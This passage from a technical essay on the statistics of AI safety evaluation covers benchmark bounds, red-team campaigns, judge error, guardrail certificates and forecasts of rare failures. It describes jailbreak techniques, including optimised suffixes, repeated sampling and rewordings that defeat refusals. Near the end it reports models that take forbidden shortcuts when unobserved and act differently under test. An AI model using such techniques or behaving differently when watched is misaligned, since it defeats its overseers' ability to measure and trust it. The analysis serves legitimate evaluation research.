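Readers update their belief by multiplying their earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, Λ₀ is about 0.07 if p is 1%. Someone who started at a 50% probability that the model is unsafe should then lower it to about 7% after a clean record. If p is 0.1%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the same person should lower it only to 44%.

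There is a boundary rate below which no affordable benchmark helps much. If evaluators can run at most N prompts and want a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, they need roughly

p > −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With N = 100,000 and both τ and r equal to one half, the boundary is about one failure in 72,000 prompts. Below that rate, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds. The choice of τ depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs τ = 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts if p is 1% and 92,097 if p is 0.01%.

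Kaur also derives a threshold failure rate above which a clean record carries more evidence than a single observed failure. For 520 prompts the threshold is 0.13%, and at p = 1% the clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This is correct but easy to misread, because a model that fails on 1% of prompts should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. As Kaur notes, a single failure favours the less safe hypothesis only when p is below twice the threshold, or about 0.27%. The clean record therefore outweighs a failure that favours the less safe hypothesis only when p is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

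A reader who doesn't want to choose two hypotheses can use the zero-failure bound. If none of 520 prompts produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57% at 95% confidence, or one in 174. Kaur urges laboratories to publish this figure instead of just stating that they saw no harmful outputs. Rare failures can still go undetected, since a model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

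### Prompts that fail together

The 0.57% figure treats the prompts as independent draws. Benchmark writers often produce them from a limited number of templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper limit rises to roughly 1.1%. If every family passed or failed as a unit, the benchmark would amount to 52 tests and the limit would be 5.6%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends that published bounds use a statistical model of the clustering itself.

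A related problem arises when evaluators sample several replies to each prompt. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early version of its language model, reported that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw such a response. But the evaluators had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful replies. Users receive individual replies, so the rate per reply matters more to them, but it can't be calculated from the published numbers. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

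### A campaign is one trial

Adaptive attackers don't make independent draws, because they choose each prompt in light of the last reply. Kaur counts a hundred such prompts from one expert as a single trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Evaluators who counted each prompt as a trial would overstate their evidence by a factor of a hundred.

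A single campaign can still be very informative. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If n separate campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If unsafe models failed on 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and safe models on 0.05%, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure for the same effect.

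A campaign with a high success rate against unsafe models might do nearly as well against safe ones, perhaps because its judge flags harmless replies or its goals are too mild. Its failures are then weak evidence of safety. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five failed campaigns divide the odds by about 7.6, less than a single failure of the more selective campaign. If the two rates are equal, a failure is no evidence either way. An attack success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

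Kaur notes that these rates are invented for illustration. To measure q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. She writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against these models.

If a campaign succeeds in nine of ten runs against the control, its true success rate could still be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. With q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign would then divide the odds by only about 2.3 instead of nine. Measuring q₀ is harder because evaluators need models they already know to be acceptably safe. If the model being evaluated can recognise a test and the control model doesn't behave the same way, the estimate of q₁ will also be too high.

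### From test prompts to real use

All of these figures describe the prompts or campaigns that the evaluators ran. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of prompts in use. Kaur points out that finding no failures in samples from Q does not bound the failure rate under P without an assumption linking the two. If all the failures lay in a region that contained almost no prompts from Q but nearly all prompts from P, the model would pass the tests and still fail on almost all prompts in use.

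One possible way to link test results to actual use is to assume a cap on how much more common any kind of prompt is in use than in the tests. If no kind is more than ten times as common, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, so the limit of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. An attacker who repeatedly sends the one prompt that causes a failure will exceed any such cap.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The average embedding similarity was 0.19 among benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they were never meant to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle this.

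### Comparing attack success rates

Many red-teaming reports compare success rates to show that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and must measure them accurately.

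Their main example is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for a rival, GCG, both against a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. For GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to each harmful request, the study sampled one reply. For Generation Exploitation, it sampled 392 replies under different settings and submitted the most promising one to the judge, so the two percentages measure different things. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

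Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far repetition alone goes by sending 160 unmodified requests to a smaller version of Llama 2 and sampling 50 replies to each, with randomness set very high. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed a similar number of tries, the best method reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that method's success may have come from repeated tries. The number of tries matters just as much for a safety claim, because a model that fails on 1% of single attempts offers little protection against someone who can try 392 times.

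The requests themselves may be poor measures of harm, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence about safety. The 160 requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten under "political activities", Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

Then there is the judge. If α is the true success rate, the average measured rate is

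(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks on two models both succeed 50% of the time. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet it reports success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

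*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this. Eight automated judges scored the same replies from two Llama models, and the measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, at 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference between the models, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The moderation tool had flagged many refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Because there was only one annotator, the human labels are a reference point rather than the truth.

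Judges that miss failures weaken null results too. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks that the annotator had labelled, so it caught only 56%. At that rate, 520 apparently clean prompts limit the true failure rate to about 1.0% instead of 0.57%. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warn about replies that a judge can't evaluate. Some systems log these as failed attacks, which hides failures, and they argue that the hidden ones are the most evasive and severe.

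### One reproduced failure

A single failure that others can reproduce avoids nearly all of these difficulties. It shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of passed tests could rule out. In Kaur's terms, if the procedure has a false-positive probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. If the failure is rare, a null result barely changes those odds.

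To show that a failure exists, a red team can choose its prompts any way it likes. It needs no Lipschitz constant, random sampling or convergence, because the claim concerns only the case it has found. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. Adaptive search is most useful here, because the features that make its statistics unreliable also help it find failures sooner. The judge must still classify the reply correctly, but a person can check a single reply carefully.

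A reproduced failure disproves a claim that a model has no failures, but failures could still be rare, and it doesn't show how many others there are. When developers fix the failure, they change the model, so it may no longer pass tests it passed before.

### Region certificates and red-teaming claims compared

| Claim | What the tester samples | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
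|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull of random runs | Random inputs from the full permitted range | A continuous system, and some chance of landing near every reachable state | The correct convex hull in the limit | Stopping after any finite number of runs |
| Lipschitz balls | Inputs spaced across the region | A true upper bound on the slope | No failures inside the certified balls | A slope bound that is too low |
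| Gaussian-process map | Inputs where the verdict is least certain | The right kernel and noise model | Correct labels on a list of inputs, within a margin and with stated confidence | A length-scale that is too long |
| Fresh random tests | Independent draws from a stated distribution, after fixing the region | Conditions in use that match that distribution | An upper bound on the failure rate | Changed conditions, an adversary, or reused tests |
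| Coverage score | Prompts chosen to fill categories or cells | A sensible list of categories | An attempt, or a failure found, in each category counted | Reading the score as a failure rate |
| Good-Turing estimate | Independent draws, with repeats recorded | A distribution that stays fixed | The chance of a new type on the next draw, correct on average | Adaptive search, or a list without repeats |
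| Clean benchmark | A fixed list of prompts | Prompts that behave like independent draws, and a judge that catches failures | An upper bound on the failure rate for that kind of prompt | Clustered prompts, missed failures, or different prompts in use |
| Failed attack campaigns | Whole campaigns, each started from scratch | Known success rates against unsafe and safe models | A calculable shift in the odds that the model is unsafe | Counting prompts as trials, or having no control model |
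| Comparison of attack success rates | Attacks on a set of harmful requests | The same goals, number of tries and judge errors on both sides | Evidence of which model yields more often to those attacks | One attack getting more tries, or a judge that errs differently on each model |
| One reproduced failure | Any prompts at all | A correct verdict on that reply | Proof that the model can fail in this way | A false positive |

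## Whether language models satisfy the assumptions

Lipschitz balls, padded hulls and Gaussian-process maps all require a distance between inputs, and the work they involve grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A drone's delay is a number, so a tester can measure the difference between two delays and test another halfway between them. A language model's prompt is a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and no token lies halfway between "open" and "close". Fresh random tests require no distance and can be used with any number of dimensions, but they do require a judge that recognises failures, a known distribution of prompts, and a model that behaves the same way in tests as in use.

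### Distance between prompts

The most obvious measure of distance between two prompts is the number of token changes needed to turn one into the other, but it tracks differences in meaning poorly. Inserting "not" can reverse a request with one change, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every token without changing the request. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, call the search for a usable and meaningful neighbourhood in token space "an open problem".

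*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a system will still detect a harmful prompt after an attacker changes a limited number of its tokens. For each prompt, the method draws a million random samples, counts how many the system detects as harmful, and uses a 99% lower confidence limit on that share to compute the certificate. Certifying 50 prompts in several configurations took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Each certificate covers a single prompt and its near variants, and the 99% confidence level applies to each prompt separately. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate among the 50 could be as high as 40%.

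Embeddings give a distance that reflects meaning better. But a tester can't test an arbitrary point in the embedding space, since there may be no text at that point. The distance also helps only if the model's behaviour changes gradually with it.

### Few dimensions

An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, far too many for any method whose sample size grows exponentially with dimension. Refusals might still depend on only a few of them, and there is some evidence for this in models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions in the activations that control whether a model refuses, with up to five dimensions in the models it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed one direction for each of 11 groups of refusals and found that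 the directions differed. Refusals on safety grounds were closer to each other than to refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

Five dimensions is few compared with thousands, but a grid with ten points along each axis would still have 100,000 points. A bigger problem is that the tester chooses prompts rather than activations. These experiments show that changing the activations along certain directions switches refusal on or off, but they don't show which features of a prompt move the activations along those directions, and there could be a great many.

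### How small changes of wording alter refusals

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, measured how consistently models refuse rewordings of a prompt they have already refused. He took 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, reworded each one 25 times, and classified the replies by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the reworded requests, and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. Yet 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o, and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1, had at least one rewording that the model fully or partly complied with.

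All 71 failures came from 18 requests, about four each. If every rewording had had the same 4.4% chance of success against GPT-4o, about 67% of the requests would have produced at least one failure. This clustering is roughly what one would expect if most of the requests were well inside a region of refusal and a minority were near its edge. The content of a request also mattered more than the style of rewording. For example, none of the rewordings obtained executable malware.

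Heverin calls the study exploratory, and both models are old. Some of the rewordings changed the request itself by asking for a more general answer. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so chance may explain some of the failures.

The effect of wording varies between models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt claimed a legal role for the user. Paraphrasing that claim in the same style and at the same length changed the number of refusals in 200 requests by one for Llama. For Apertus, the number rose from 34 to 57 with one role and from 29 to 55 with another. These extra refusals are the harmless kind of error, but they show that a tester can't assume one model is as sensitive to wording as another.

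*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) traces some refusals of harmless requests to a single word, though it describes the effects as modest and covers only small open-weight models. Sensitivity to single words limits the size of Lipschitz balls, the regions certified around passed tests. Suppose a safety score runs from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5, and changing one word can move it from 1 to 0. Then the Lipschitz constant L is at least 1 per word. Even a perfect score is only 0.5 above the threshold, so it certifies a radius of at most half a word, which contains no prompt except the one tested.

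### Maps of failure regions

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold of Failure* that failures form continuous regions and that testers should map them. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirectly it phrases a request and how much authority it claims, and these two scores place the prompt on a square. The researchers divide the square into 625 cells, run 15,000 queries, and keep the prompt with the highest harm score in each cell. A harm score above 0.5 counts as a failure.

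| Model | Cells filled | Filled cells with a failure | Appearance of the failure region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | Almost solid |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | Fragmented, with safe cells in between |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | Empty |

Munshi and colleagues estimate a Lipschitz constant of 6.75 for Llama-3-8B. At that value, a prompt with a harm score of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.3/6.75, or 0.044, about the width of one cell. Hundreds of such tests could cover the square, so the certificate would be feasible if the constant were right.

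The score probably isn't Lipschitz in indirectness and claimed authority, because these two coordinates leave out most of what a prompt contains. Two prompts can be equally indirect and claim equal authority while one asks for a recipe and the other for a weapon. If two prompts at the same point get different scores, no finite Lipschitz constant L exists. Munshi and colleagues assume that the space is continuous and has few dimensions, but they acknowledge that the true set of failures probably has more than two dimensions.

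The solid region on the Llama map is weaker evidence of smoothness than it looks. A single success marks a cell, so a good search will produce a solid region even if successes and failures are thoroughly mixed. The other evidence suggests a rough boundary. Scores changed abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority in all three models, and small changes in the coordinates could flip GPT-OSS-20B between safe and unsafe.

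An adaptive search found no failures in GPT-5-Mini. This is encouraging because the same search found hundreds in Llama-3-8B, but it left 28% of the cells in GPT-5-Mini's map untested. Shorter searches of 3,000 queries found failures in all five of the other models that Munshi and colleagues tried.

### A reliable score

A drone's clearance is a physical distance, but the harmfulness of a reply is usually judged by another model, and the result can depend heavily on how the tester converts those judgments into a score. GPT-5-Mini's highest score, for example, was exactly 0.50 under every search method, including random prompts. The listed settings give equal weight to the judges' votes of safe or unsafe and to the probabilities they state. If those settings were used, a reply that neither judge votes unsafe can't score above 0.50, so the "hard ceiling" in the paper may come from the formula.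 The model still produced nothing that the judges voted unsafe. But a score that jumps whenever a vote changes is poorly suited to methods that assume smoothness.

Some certificates define harm by the judge's verdict. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk of a model's outputs, as determined by a guardrail model. If the guardrail misses a harmful reply, the reply counts as safe and the certificate remains valid. How much the bound tells us about actual harm therefore depends on the guardrail's accuracy, and the HarmBench classifier discussed earlier missed 21 of 48 successful attacks.

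Testers can bound the judge's error from a sample of labelled replies. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives such a bound, which remains informative on a dataset of jailbreak attempts. The guarantee applies only to one combination of model, sampling settings, system prompt and prompt distribution. Changing any of these requires a new labelled sample, so a developer who updates the model every month has to recertify the judge each time.

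### Verifying guardrails in representation space

*Beyond Red-Teaming* tries to avoid sampling prompts altogether. Its subject is guardrail classifiers, which read a prompt or reply and block it if a score exceeds a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues trained three of them, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier first turns the text into a vector x, its representation. The last layer, called the classification head, then computes

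z = w · x + b

and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ, which always rises as z rises. The verification covers only this last layer.

To specify what counts as harmful, the researchers ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier and recorded the vectors. They then drew a box around these points, rotated to fit the cloud as tightly as possible. If coordinate i of the box runs from l_i to u_i, the lowest value of z anywhere in it is

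z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b,

because one can minimise each coordinate separately. If σ(z_min) is above τ, the classifier blocks every point in the box. This needs no Lipschitz constant and no search, and it takes one pass over the coordinates.

Every box failed because it contained points that the classifier would let through. This happened for all three classifiers, at both thresholds, and whether the researchers used one box or a separate box for each cluster of prompts. They describe these points as safety holes. However, several of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes already scored far below the threshold, some as low as 0.002. A single box around all the prompts had to fail because it included those prompts. Running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have been enough to show that this box fails.

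The second kind of certificate is probabilistic. Kezins and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds, to the harmful vectors. For a cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ, z is normally distributed with mean w · μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The classifier blocks the part of the cloud where z is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and combining the blocked shares of all the clouds gives the share of the modelled harmful mass that it blocks.

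They calculated this at two thresholds. The optimal one balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms, and the pessimistic one is low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in an evaluation set. That set also contained 100 harmless prompts, so the reported precision shows how many of them each classifier blocked:

| Classifier | Modelled mass blocked, optimal threshold | Harmful prompts caught, optimal threshold | Modelled mass blocked, pessimistic threshold | Harmless prompts blocked, pessimistic threshold |
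|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 of 100 | 80% | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 86 of 100 | 100% | 59 of 100 |

(For Llama-3.1-8B the two thresholds are the same.)

BERT reaches 100% but blocks most harmless prompts in doing so. The figure also applies to the fitted cloud rather than to the prompts themselves, since at least one of the toxic prompts behind it scored 0.07 or less, well below the pessimistic threshold of 0.13.

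The certified shares agree poorly with the counts. Llama-3.1-8B caught all 100 harmful prompts in the evaluation set but has a certificate of only 80%, while GPT-2 caught 85 and has a certificate of 90%. The sample is small, and the researchers also used it to choose the thresholds, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 55% and 86% for BERT if both figures describe similar prompts. The fitted clouds are a more likely cause. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors have so many coordinates that the researchers had to ignore correlations between them, which can make the variance of z wrong. They could instead compute a binomial bound from the number of the 10,000 prompts that each classifier blocks. This would need no assumption about the shape of the cloud, as long as the prompts were random draws from the distribution of interest.

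### From representations back to prompts

Even if a box passed, the certified region would not exactly match the prompts people send. The box contains vectors that no text produces, so a failure in it may be harmless. Kezins and colleagues can't turn a failing vector back into a prompt to check.

Harmful text whose vector lies outside the region is the more dangerous mismatch. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of new toxic prompts, and dividing it into several boxes raised this to at most 28%. The Gaussian mixture contained up to 97%, but those new prompts came from the same dataset as the old ones. The region was not designed to represent other kinds of harm, such as weapons or breaches of privacy, and Kezins and colleagues say that these categories receive no certificate.

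An attacker would also look for wording whose vector falls outside the region. Whether such wording exists depends on the many layers that turn text into vectors, and this method doesn't verify those layers. Proving that none exists would require bounding how far a change of wording can move the vector, which would bring back the problem of distance between prompts.

### Certificates over stated prompt distributions

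Random sampling avoids that problem because it needs no geometry. *Lumos* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which applies the holdout test to prompts from a distribution that the tester writes down. The tester might claim, for example, that a model responds safely to at least 99% of a specified distribution of harmful requests.

*BEAVER* (2025) applies this to prompts that combine a request with an adversarial context, taken from banks that follow earlier work by Chaudhary and colleagues. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a single reply is weak evidence of how likely the prompt is to produce a bad output. *BEAVER* removes this source of uncertainty by calculating guaranteed bounds on that probability for each prompt. It uses sampling only to generalise from 300 prompts to the prompt distribution.

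In its privacy test, a prompt counts as risky if the model reveals an address from a leaked Enron dataset more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of the five models. The five intervals overlapped, so 300 prompts were not enough to show that any model leaked less than another.

That certificate establishes danger, which is easier than establishing safety. If none of the 300 prompts had caused a failure, the tester could have certified a failure rate of at most 1%. But each request comes with only 100 to 200 contexts, chosen uniformly, so a 1% failure rate would still allow an average of one or two failing contexts per request, and someone who can try every context will find them. The certificate also doesn't cover contexts outside the bank, and the uniform weights don't reflect how often people use each one.

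Conversations are harder to cover than single prompts because each message can depend on the model's last reply. If every turn is safe with probability at least 99%, the simplest lower bound on the probability that a 50-turn conversation stays safe is 0.99^50, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets a tighter bound by grouping the stages of a conversation into a few "modes" in embedding space. It bounds the probability of staying safe within each mode and when moving between modes, then takes the worst possible route through them. In experiments on six models, observed safety was above the certified bounds. The improvement depends on conversations having this mode structure.

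The distribution is even harder to write down for agents that work for hours. In a 2026 account of its long-running models, OpenAI says evaluations should match the distribution and length of tasks in deployment. It paused the internal deployment of one model after incidents, then built new evaluations from the failures it observed. It reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. Building evaluations from observed failures makes the test distribution more realistic, but the distribution can include a type of failure only after someone has seen it.

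### Extrapolating to large deployments

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then receive billions from users. Even if both sets come from the same distribution, deployment will produce failures that were too rare to appear in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict these failures by assuming that the most dangerous prompts follow a regular pattern.

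They start from the elicitation probability p of each prompt, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never produced a harmful reply can still have a p of one in a million. These small values contain information that a plain count of failures would miss. The method then has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every test prompt and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
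2. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of the test prompts score at least as high as each one.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is that fraction.
4. Extend the line to a larger n to predict the highest p among n prompts in use.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. On a straight line, −ln p is multiplied by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Here that factor is 0.75, because −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91. The next two values are 5.18 and 3.89, so the method predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a p of at least 0.56%, and one in 100,000 has a p of at least 2.1%.

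The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which CLEVER also used to estimate a Lipschitz constant. For many distributions, the distribution of the largest values in big samples approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, whose tail is a straight line on this scale. They support the assumption with experiments and an analogy to the scaling laws of model training.

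The main experiments used up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability p that each of four Claude models would produce a particular harmful sentence. When 900 prompts were used to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

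A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would reach a p above 50%.

The method fails if the ten highest scores don't represent the tail. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual feature that raises p to 90%, while all the other prompts follow the line in the example. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including no such prompt. In that case, the line will predict a highest p of about 2% among 90,000 prompts. But a deployment of 90,000 prompts has an 83% chance of including at least one with the feature. These rare prompts are like the drone's failure pocket, and fitting the line more carefully won't reveal them.

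Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They point out that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model, which their experiments don't cover. They leave uncertainty estimates for later work, so their forecast has no stated confidence and a developer can't use it as a certificate. A steeply rising forecast still gives the developer a reason to act before any harmful reply has appeared.

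### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Recent models often notice that they may be in a test, but this doesn't necessarily change what they do. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. Anthropic gave little indication of the direction or size of the effect on behavior.

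Other measurements differ on whether models behave better or worse when tested. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in production, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose did, and naming the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

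A certificate from 299 clean tests bounds the failure rate at 1% under test conditions. If failures were five times as common in use, as in the shortcut experiment, the bound there would be about 5%. The tester can't determine this factor from the tests alone, and running more tests doesn't help because each one has the same bias. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with production can measure the factor, but only for a model already in use.
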